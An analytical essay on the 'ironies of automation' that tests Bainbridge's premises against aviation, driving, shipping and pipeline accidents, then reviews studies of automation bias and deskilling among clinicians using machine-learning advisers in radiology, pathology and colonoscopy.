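On 31 May 2009 an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris. Less than four hours later, at night over the Atlantic, ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board.

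The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed those minutes from flight recorders that had lain on the seabed for almost two years. Times in the table are measured from when the autopilot disconnected. In a stall, air meets the wings at too steep an angle for them to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

| Time | What happened | Match with Bainbridge's premises |
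|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The autopilot disconnects with an alarm. The co-pilot who is flying takes control and pulls the nose up sharply. | People take over when something has already gone wrong |
| 0:11 | His colleague says they have lost the speeds. Neither calls for the procedure for unreliable airspeed. | People struggle to recall knowledge they rarely use |
| About 0:25 | The colleague sees that they are climbing and asks him to descend. He lowers the nose, but not enough. | None |
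| 0:31 | The airspeed on the left-hand display becomes valid again. | None |
| 0:46 | The stall warning begins, and sounds for 54 seconds. The co-pilot selects full thrust and pulls the nose up. | Manual skill is missing |
| 1:37 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the stall warning soon stops. | Knowledge of the current state takes time to build up |
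| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea, still stalled. | None |

The captain's return matches Bainbridge's account most clearly. Unlike the manual operators she described, he had no time to find out what had been happening. The aircraft was close to the altitude at which he had left it, so he could not tell that it had climbed and stalled, and his colleagues could only say that they had lost control and tried everything.

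The accident fits the argument about lost manual skill less closely. Neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, where an aircraft cruises much closer to a stall than at lower altitudes. They had done their stall exercises at low altitude, and had expected the warning. This is closer to never learning a skill ("never-skilling") than to losing one.

The premise about vigilance does not fit this accident. The co-pilots reacted immediately when the autopilot disconnected, and the BEA heard no sign of drowsiness on the cockpit recording.

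Other parts of the accident support Norman's complaint about poor feedback. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed but displayed no message to tell the crew. The flight director disappeared and came back several times, and it was showing a command to climb when the long stall warning began. The stall warning also became misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the sensor readings it relied on. Raising the nose could therefore silence the warning, and lowering the nose could bring it back. At least twice, the co-pilot apparently responded to the returning warning by pulling up. By then it was probably too late to recover, but even a well-practised pilot might have found the warning confusing.

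Surprise mattered too. The BEA simulated the first minute and found that without the co-pilot's inputs the aircraft would have rolled gradually but stayed close to its altitude. It attributes his first sharp pull on the stick to shock, made worse by his lack of practice at high altitude. A machine that rarely fails makes surprise more likely, though surprise isn't one of Bainbridge's premises.

### Asiana 214

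On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco in clear weather. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. The pilot was a captain learning to fly the 777 under an instructor. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, he had 9,684 flight hours but had flown the 777 with instructors for only 33.5. He had used radio guidance to the runway on all his earlier approaches during those flights.

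*Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how the pilot came in too high. He selected an autopilot mode to descend faster, but the aircraft began to climb because it was below the altitude set in the autopilot. He switched the autopilot off and pulled the thrust back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts the engines to hold a chosen speed, into a mode that did not control speed, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.

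At 500 feet the speed was right, but the engines were idling and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of 700. The crew should have abandoned the landing then. At about 200 feet they realized they were low and slow, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, which was too late. Three of the 291 passengers died.

According to the NTSB, Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. Investigators judged that the pilot would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power if he had had more practice flying the 777 by hand. They recommended that Asiana allow more manual flying. They also found that the pilot misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle worked together, and that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had not explained these systems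 adequately.

The Asiana crash supports Bainbridge's view that operators need practice, but it is weaker evidence that automation had eroded the pilot's skill or knowledge. He had begun flying the 777 only 20 days earlier and may not have finished learning how it worked. An NTSB investigator quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation cited a 2012 study in which 60% of pilots did not feel fully comfortable with their understanding of an automatic flight system until they had used it in service for about three months. Fatigue and poor communication also contributed to the crash, and the instructor was supervising a trainee for the first time.

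### The Uber test car in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had put a person behind the wheel whose job was mostly to watch the road and the automated driving system, so this crash is better evidence about monitoring than either of the airline accidents.

The operator had been running the car for about 19 minutes before the crash, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. According to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*, the automated system detected the pedestrian, Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her or predicted her path. The NTSB found that the operator's phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The operator began to steer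 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

Uber's modified Volvo came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but METRO Magazine reports that both were deactivated while Uber's experimental system was driving. This left a person as the main protection against the system's errors.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid or lessen the crash in which an experimental Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. The agency named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause, and Uber's poor oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a site about human factors, finds it surprising that the NTSB put the operator first, because research shows that people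 become less vigilant after even short periods of monitoring.

Mackworth's finding is a good reason not to rely on a person who only watches, but it does not describe this failure very well. His volunteers missed signals they were trying to detect, whereas this operator had been looking at her phone throughout the trip. Complacency fits better. Deskilling does not fit, because braking for a pedestrian required no unusual driving skill.

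### Ships, pipelines and a weak pilot

Strauch describes a cruise ship whose captain and staff captain entered the wrong sea state into its automatic steering system. The ship began to wander, and alarms went off because it had reached its turn limit. They raised the limit, which allowed larger turns, then left the second mate in charge. He saw the turns growing, didn't know why, and began steering by hand. His corrections made the swings larger until the ship leaned 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board. This closely matches Bainbridge's warning about operators who set a process swinging when they take over.

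In another of Strauch's cases, an oil pipeline ruptured in Michigan in 2010 and operators in a distant control room misread the alarms for more than 17 hours. They thought a gap had formed in the flow of oil, so they twice restarted the pumps to close it, which pushed more oil out through the rupture. More than 800,000 gallons spilled. The supervisors they called in made the same mistake. Bainbridge had warned that supervisors might be no better prepared than operators, but ambiguous alarms could also mislead people who run a pipeline by hand.

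Automation can also hide a weakness it did not cause. Strauch describes a captain who had failed two flight examinations and passed each on the second try. On his new aircraft he usually let the autopilot fly the approach, but he still had to control the speed himself. In 1994, during an approach in snow to Columbus, Ohio, he watched the flight path and let the speed fall until the aircraft stalled.

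*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reports that in cloud computing, cheap resources can lead developers to bypass company procedures and build less dependable systems. This problem has little to do with fading skill. Baxter and colleagues relied on published or reported cases from three fields, and acknowledge that such cases make it hard to tell how common the ironies are.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

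Some crews fail to override a machine for reasons that have little to do with lost skill. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were close to stalling. It relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings. If the pilots raised the nose, the software could push it down again a few seconds later.

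Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals before the first crash. The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct the nose-down movement. But Boeing's tests had not included the other alerts that the same sensor failure would set off. Indonesian investigators found that the captain in the first crash countered the software more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, and the aircraft dived soon afterwards.

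The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor that MCAS used to move the tail. They then had to bring the nose up by turning a wheel by hand, but this took too much force at the aircraft's high speed. According to Ethiopian investigators, the motor came back on and the software pushed the nose down again. In the six steps of an override, the Indonesian crew lacked information they needed for a diagnosis, and the Ethiopian crew lacked a control that worked at that speed. Crew performance still mattered. Indonesian investigators noted the first officer's difficulty with procedures, and the NTSB thought the Ethiopian report should have covered the crew's performance in more detail.

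The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, had handled the same fault on the same aircraft. They switched off the motor, adjusted the tail by hand and flew on to Jakarta. The fault was therefore survivable, though one crew's success does not show that most crews would have managed it. The first crew's report to the maintenance staff left out the stall warning and their switching off of the motor, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

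### What investigations leave out

The BEA also examined 13 other flights on which similar aircraft had lost reliable airspeed readings. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits, but the BEA found no evidence that any crew had applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four crews did not identify the problem. Crews that heard a stall warning tended to consider it irrelevant.

The crew of Air France 447 made several of the same mistakes as crews who lost their airspeed readings and landed safely. The other pilots mostly held the aircraft steady or descended, and the readings came back within a few minutes. Air France 447's sharp climb was a more important difference than its crew's failure to find the right procedure, which someone who studied only the crash might conclude was fatal.

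Crews probably fail less often than the one crash among these 14 flights (7%) suggests. The BEA left out other events because it had too little information about them, and it found that crews often reported incidents too imprecisely for anyone to learn from them. Successful recoveries are probably more likely than crashes to be missing.

Pilots routinely handle smaller faults. According to the 2013 report for the FAA, which drew on observers who rode in cockpits during normal flights, pilots manage a malfunction on about 20% of flights. In 2019 Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA applied this figure to 244 million flights made between 2007 and 2016 and estimated that pilots had managed about 49 million malfunctions, compared with 388 accidents over the same period.

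Accident reports leave out much of the work crews do to handle malfunctions, but the figure of 49 million malfunctions is not a count of rescues. Many were probably minor, and many had nothing to do with automation. A better measure of people's ability to override automation would be the proportion of its dangerous failures that crews corrected in time. Nobody appears to have a reliable count of either the failures or the corrections.

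### The long fall in airline accidents

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torres of MIT (2024) calculated that commercial flights worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk fell by a factor of about 39 while automation spread through the cockpit. In 2024, the International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights, or one for every 5.8 million flights.

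As cockpits became more automated, engines also became more reliable, weather forecasts improved, crews trained to work better as teams, and airlines began to collect and share data about incidents. The worldwide total therefore cannot show how much of the fall in accidents was due to automation.

Airbus's accident statistics show fewer fatal losses of control per flight among jets whose computers keep pilots within safe limits than among the previous generation of jets. Airbus sells the newer jets, however, and they also differ in other ways, so automation may not explain the whole difference. Air France 447 was one of these jets, but it lost that protection when it lost its airspeed readings, and it then stalled.

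Some of the automation behind the safer record leaves the pilot in control. A ground proximity warning system alerts the pilot, who then has to pull up, and a collision-avoidance system usually recommends a climb or descent for the pilot to fly. Neither takes away the routine practice that Bainbridge feared operators would lose. The record is therefore good evidence that automation in general made flying safer, but it does not show that each further transfer of control to the machine did.

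### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Driverless taxis are a test of the proposal to stop relying on a person as the fallback. Waymo, which runs a large driverless service in the United States, had covered 127 million miles with no driver by the end of September 2025. The company estimated that its cars had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury, and about 80% fewer causing any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

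Waymo produced both the crash figures and the comparison. US regulators require companies to report crashes, so outsiders can check many of the numbers. The human benchmark is harder to get right because people do not report every crash and the average car on the road is older than Waymo's. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. Much of the advantage remained when the researchers compared Waymo's cars with newer human-driven cars.

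These results are encouraging for injuries, but Waymo has driven too few miles for them to show much about deaths. At the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 127 million miles would produce about 1.5 deaths, so a single bad crash could change the comparison. Waymo has also driven mostly on city streets in places with mild weather.

These figures also don't show that a driverless car is safer than a similar car with an attentive person as backup. Showing that would require comparing the two in similar driving conditions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2024 that it had found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. This fits Norman's preference for full automation, but the cars in that research were privately owned and driven on different roads from Waymo's taxis.

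People still help driverless cars remotely. According to Waymo, a car in an unclear situation can request information from a remote worker, such as which lanes are closed, while it continues to drive itself. It can also reject the worker's suggestion.

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many traffic lights failed that Waymo's cars sent remote staff a surge of requests for confirmation. The answers were slow, and stationary cars added to the congestion. Remote staff who can easily help one car may be unable to help hundreds at once.

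Pulling over to stop is not always safe either. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Its designers had not prepared it to recognise someone trapped underneath.

### Recurring failures and overall safety

The failure pattern Bainbridge described recurs. On the cruise ship and on Air France 447, trained people took over without understanding what was happening, and their corrections made things worse. The two cases involved different machines and industries, so a flaw in one design cannot explain both. But accident reports cannot show how often the pattern occurs, and investigators who know Bainbridge's argument may see that pattern more readily in hindsight.

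These accidents support some of her premises better than others. In several, the people involved did not know what the machine was doing or how it worked. None clearly shows that an expert lost a skill through years of automation, because investigators seldom know how well the person performed before.

The claim that automation makes systems less safe overall is much weaker. Aviation accident rates fell enormously as automation spread, which is hard to reconcile with a large overall harm. Early injury data for driverless taxis also count against the claim. The ship and pipeline cases cannot settle the question for their industries because they don't show how many accidents automation prevented. For cars whose drivers must be ready to take over, the evidence so far shows neither a clear benefit nor a clear harm.

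## Why a machine-learning adviser that is usually right is hard to overrule

The pilots of Air France 447 had to take over an aircraft that the autopilot had been flying for hours. A radiologist who reads head scans with a machine-learning adviser never gives up control like that. The software marks what looks like bleeding, but she opens every scan and signs every report, so she seems much better placed than a pilot to override the machine.

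### An adviser and an autopilot, step by step

The table compares the two jobs at each step of an override.

| Step | Pilot supervising an autopilot | Radiologist with an adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | Often hears an alarm, as when the autopilot disconnects | Hears nothing, and a wrong answer looks like a right one |
| Work out what it is | Has to catch up with what the aircraft has been doing | Has the scan in front of her, but may be unable to trace the software's reasons |
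| Decide not to follow the machine | Often has no choice, because the autopilot has switched itself off | Has to back her own reading against software that is nearly always right |
| Know what to do instead | Has to fly by hand, perhaps with little recent practice | Has to read the scan, which is her daily work |
| Do it in time | Has seconds or minutes | Usually has longer, unless many scans are waiting |
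| Have authority and working controls | Usually has both | Has both, because nothing happens until she signs |

The adviser makes the later steps easier and the earlier ones, detection and diagnosis, harder. According to the AIChE article described above, operators in process plants mostly fail at those earlier steps, so the radiologist's advantages are in the later steps, where people need them least.

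Her daily practice may also be less useful than it seems. When she works without the software, she has to search the whole scan and commit to an answer, but with it she can just check whether the marked areas seem reasonable. This is quicker and usually gives the same result, so she may gradually start agreeing with the software instead of judging the scan herself.

An aircraft's computers can compare several airspeed readings, but software that reads head scans often has no second measurement to check its answer against. It may display a confidence score, but the score can be high when the answer is wrong. The software learned from past scans, so it is more likely to fail on kinds that were rare among them, such as scans of patients with unusual implants. Its confidence score depends on the same past scans. The radiologist may have seen the software read thousands of ordinary scans correctly,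 but she can infer little from that about an unusual one.

A radiologist may also be unable to check the reasoning of an image-reading program. Bainbridge wanted computers to use methods that operators could follow, but a modern program of this kind combines millions of numbers that have no meaning to a radiologist.

An update can also make her experience with the software outdated. Suppose she has learned over two years that it misses small bleeds near the base of the skull, so she always checks there twice. A new version finds these bleeds but starts to miss older ones that have faded to the same grey as the brain. The manufacturer correctly announces that the new version is more accurate, and she keeps double-checking the base of the skull instead of looking again for faded bleeds.

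Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how people handle errors that come without an alarm. They gave 36 programmers an AI agent that wrote short pieces of code, which the programmers could test and correct before handing them in. Some of the code failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. Other code passed the check but contained a hidden error, such as ignoring refunds in a billing program.

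The programmers knew that the check covered only basic functions, and they readily identified the visible failures. But they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden errors. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the error, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, the programmers did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. But many of these checks, such as running the supplied example again, could not have revealed the error. A programmer could expose the billing error by entering a charge and an equal refund, then seeing whether the balance came to zero. In five tasks, programmers ran a test that exposed the error but misread the result. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the error, so the overall figure is a poor guide to how often programmers miss errors in general.

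### Fewer errors, less practice

If the radiologist reads 11,000 scans a year and the adviser is wrong in 5% of them, she has 550 occasions to overrule it, or more than ten a week. If it is wrong in 0.1%, she has 11, or fewer than one a month.

She learns only from the errors that somebody discovers, and discovering them can take a long time. In breast screening, for instance, it may take years of follow-up to establish that a patient did not have cancer. If she finds out about half of the 11 errors, she has five or six a year to learn from among 11,000 scans.

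Dissanayake's experiment suggests that seeing an error may keep people alert only briefly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six programmers, so the evidence is weak. If the effect is real, an error that a radiologist saw three weeks ago no longer helps them catch the next one.

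The more accurate adviser is still better for patients, just as the automated plant in the earlier example had fewer accidents even though its operators were out of practice. If the radiologist catches 90% of the less accurate adviser's 550 errors, she misses 55, which is more than the 11 she would miss if she caught none of the more accurate adviser's errors.

### Who is right when they disagree

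Even with practice, the radiologist will usually be wrong when she disagrees with a very accurate adviser. Suppose a scan shows either bleeding or no bleeding. The adviser is right with probability *a* and the radiologist, reading alone, with probability *p*. Assume for now that their errors are independent.

If the adviser is right, they disagree only when she is wrong, which has probability 1 − *p*. If the adviser is wrong, they disagree only when she is right, which has probability *p*. Bayes' rule, which turns these into the chance that the adviser is right given a disagreement, says:

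P(adviser right | they disagree) = a(1 − p) ÷ [a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p]

If the adviser is right 99% of the time and an operator reading scans is right 90% of the time, the chance that the adviser is right when they disagree is 0.099 ÷ (0.099 + 0.009), or about 92%. In 11,000 scans they would disagree 1,188 times, and the operator would be right in 99 of those cases.

Suppose an adviser is right 99% of the time on yes-or-no judgements, and an operator's accuracy slips to 80%. If their errors are independent, the adviser is right in about 96% of the cases where they disagree (0.198 ÷ (0.198 + 0.008)). The more skill the operator loses, the more reasonable it becomes for her to defer.

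To improve on the adviser, she has to pick out the 99 cases in which she is right from the 1,089 in which she is wrong. The odds start at 11 to 1 against her, so overriding is worthwhile only if her evidence is more than 11 times as likely to turn up when the adviser is wrong as when it is right. If her accuracy were 80%, the evidence would have to be about 25 times as likely. A slight feeling that the scan looks odd probably isn't strong enough evidence. Blur from the patient moving might be, if she knows that blur confuses the software.

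This treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If missing a bleed does 20 times as much harm as a needless second test, she should order the test even when her suspicion has only a one-in-twelve chance of being right.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the adviser was right 75% of the time. When participants overrode it, they were more than twice as likely to add an error as to correct one. Overriding it at random would add three errors for each one corrected, so participants may have done only slightly better than chance. Changing how the adviser presented its answer affected how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

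People and software often make errors on the same cases, because a scan that is hard for one may be hard for the other. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without a model's help. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted diagnoses. In at least 81 of those (68%), the pathologist had also been wrong without help. The trial's figures imply that unaided pathologists were wrong in only about 17% of all cases.

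Suppose the radiologist is right in 90% of cases overall, but in only a third of the cases that the adviser gets wrong. The adviser is then right in about 97% of their disagreements. It makes 110 errors a year, and she disagrees with it on only about 37 of them. In the other 73, she independently reaches the same wrong answer, so being more willing to override the adviser would not help in those cases.

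Even if she is right in every case the adviser gets wrong, the adviser is still right in about 91% of their disagreements, because she makes 1,100 errors a year and it makes 110. She therefore has to recognize the adviser's hard cases as well as judge them correctly.

Deferring to a very accurate adviser is therefore often reasonable. Overriding it helps only when the person has information the adviser lacks or can recognize cases it handles poorly. This quantifies Bainbridge's problem of asking a person to check a machine that makes better decisions than they do.

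### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Researchers often count every case of following wrong advice as automation bias. By the calculation above, some of these people may have made a sensible decision that turned out badly. Whether they did depends on how much they could have known, which varies widely between experiments.

The best-known result comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

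| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops overstate the harm from wrong advice. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not test how well the radiologists performed without any suggestions. Correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the first column, so part of each drop is a benefit of good advice.

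*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures to ordinary practice, because the radiologists were responding to a simulated product. Ten correct suggestions in a row had given them some reason to trust it, and nobody told them that it would then be wrong 30% of the time. The experiment still shows that even very experienced radiologists can miss errors in a task they know well.

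People also follow wrong advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and others, in which humans had written all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy regardless of how it was labelled.

The effort needed to overrule the adviser also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. A radiologist faces the same kind of extra work when accepting a report takes one click but rejecting it means typing a new one.

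But people also reject good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups were significantly more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

Something similar may happen in hospitals. DOTmed reports on a trial of about 55,000 women in Stockholm, in which software read mammograms alongside two radiologists. Clinicians called back 4.6% of the women flagged only by the software, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist, even though the software found cancer at a higher rate. Some of those rejections were surely correct, since most flagged women do not have cancer. Still, these clinicians did not generally find it hard to overrule the software when it flagged a woman.

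### Findings that the adviser does not flag

A radiologist can examine and reject a false mark from the software, but when the software misses a cancer, she sees an unmarked image, as she does for most healthy patients.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested both kinds of error using commercial software rather than invented suggestions. Ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the software, then read them again with it six weeks later. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 normal mammograms that it wrongly marked.

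Of the cancers that the software missed, the median share that readers detected fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they fixed their gaze on those images slightly less often with the software, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. But they cleared a median of 39% of the normal mammograms with false marks when they used the software, compared with 21% without it.

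The improvement is surprising, since the software was wrong about these mammograms. One explanation is that its marks came with scores, and a low score may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, none scoring above 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it when reading alone, but only two did so with the software.

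Alternatively, the readers may have become more reluctant to call anything suspicious in the second round, which would make them both miss more cancers and clear more normal mammograms. The experiment cannot rule this out because every reader worked alone first and with the software second. It was also a small pilot study, and the researchers selected the cases so that the software missed 14 of the 40 cancers. Even so, a fall of 32 percentage points is a good reason to take missed findings at least as seriously as false marks.

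An adviser may also leave out something it could have found, because nobody asked about it. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 descriptions of scans that each showed both a lung nodule and a more urgent problem, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. When he asked four large language models to report all significant findings, they mentioned the urgent problem almost every time. But when he asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned the urgent problem in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model.

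When Shin told the models in this experiment to report only the nodule, none of them ever mentioned the urgent problem, which is unsurprising because they were following the instruction. The request for a detailed work-up is more worrying, because a doctor might well make it without meaning to exclude anything else. The study is a single-author preprint that used artificial descriptions and models that newer ones have since surpassed. One of the seven models Shin tested across all his experiments kept reporting safety problems regardless, so the omission is not inevitable.

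The doctor may miss the same problem for the same reason. Shin describes an experiment in which researchers put a picture of a gorilla into a chest scan and asked radiologists to look for lung nodules. They found that 83% of the radiologists failed to report the gorilla, though many had looked straight at it. A radiologist who asks an adviser about a nodule is probably thinking about the nodule, so she may not notice that the answer leaves out something else.

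### Seeing the advice before or after deciding

In a test described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, rating a mammogram before seeing the software's rating did little to protect radiologists from the software's errors. A team led by Filippo Pesapane had six radiologists read 200 mammograms and changed 30% of the software's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw a wrong rating first, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they gave their own rating first, they changed a correct one to match the software's wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%).

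Committing to an answer first seemed to help little, but the two figures measure slightly different things. Some of the radiologists who saw the wrong rating first might have made the same mistake without it. The second figure counts only those who abandoned a correct answer, so it is clearer evidence of harm. The least experienced radiologists were more likely than the most experienced to follow wrong advice in either order, but each group had only two people.

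*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much smaller effect in pathology. Experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and could revise their estimates after seeing the software's. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the software in moving their estimate across a threshold of 25%. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 (about 7% of all assessments) replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure left this rate about the same but made the resulting errors larger.

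The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the software was right, while Pesapane's 33.9% covers only cases with wrong advice, so the two figures cannot be directly compared.

Recording an opinion before seeing the advice at least makes it possible to see what the advice changed. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) goes further and argues for combining the person's independent judgement with the machine's, rather than letting the person revise that judgement after seeing the advice.

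### Advisers that show evidence or express doubt

Besides giving an answer, an adviser can show which part of an image affected the answer, explain its reasoning or indicate that it may be wrong. This could give people a way to tell when the adviser is dealing with a case it handles poorly, which they need according to the calculation above.

In a further round of Pesapane's experiment, the software added heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced its rating. The radiologists then followed wrong advice about half as often, in 17.8% of cases when they saw it first and 17.2% when they saw it second. A heatmap centred on healthy tissue is a good reason to doubt the rating. However, the radiologists used the heatmaps only after reading the same mammograms twice, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

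Scores can help even without an explanation. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), the software scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. On average, radiologists were better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without it when they had the scores. Half of the 150 mammograms showed cancer, far more than in ordinary screening.

Written explanations have more complicated effects. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases each. Some worked alone, while others received a diagnosis from GPT-4, an older language model. The diagnosis came with little or no explanation, as one of five ranked possibilities, or with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points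 more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures give little support for this. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the diagnoses given with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of those given alone. When the model listed five ranked possibilities, they followed its top choice 80.0% of the time. The reasoning probably helped mainly by making correct diagnoses more convincing. The model was also right in 80% of cases when it gave its reasoning and 75% when it did not, but the reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this difference.

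*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that when a model's answer was biased, physicians often did no better on a second attempt and sometimes did worse. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. A fluent argument may be just as persuasive for a wrong diagnosis as for a right one.

Warning users about a particular answer has shown more promise. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than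 the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The physicians who saw the warnings had help finding suspicious recommendations. The ratings came from three other language models, which could presumably recognise many of the planted errors. But if a patient has a disease so unusual that all three models get it wrong, the light could be green for a wrong diagnosis, giving the physician one more reason to accept it.

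## Whether people perform worse without machine-learning advice after using it

A radiologist using a machine-learning tool may accept a wrong suggestion. She may also be getting worse at reading scans on her own, and nobody would find out until she had to work without the tool. Bainbridge feared this for people who follow a computer's advice. Most of the direct evidence now comes from colonoscopy, where doctors record what they find in every examination and many have worked both with and without such a tool.

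During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes polyps, small growths on the lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The machine-learning tool analyses the video as the endoscopist watches and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards.

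### A lower detection rate in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021. The clinics were in a trial that automatically switched the tool on some days and off on others, so doctors could not choose when to have it. They compared examinations done without the tool in roughly the three months before it arrived and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after its arrival.

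The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. Before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without the tool, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most.

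The recorded differences between the patients in the two periods explain very little of the fall in detection. These doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. Age alone would lower the detection rate by six percentage points only if the share of older patients fell by about 29 points, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59. The second period also had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged.

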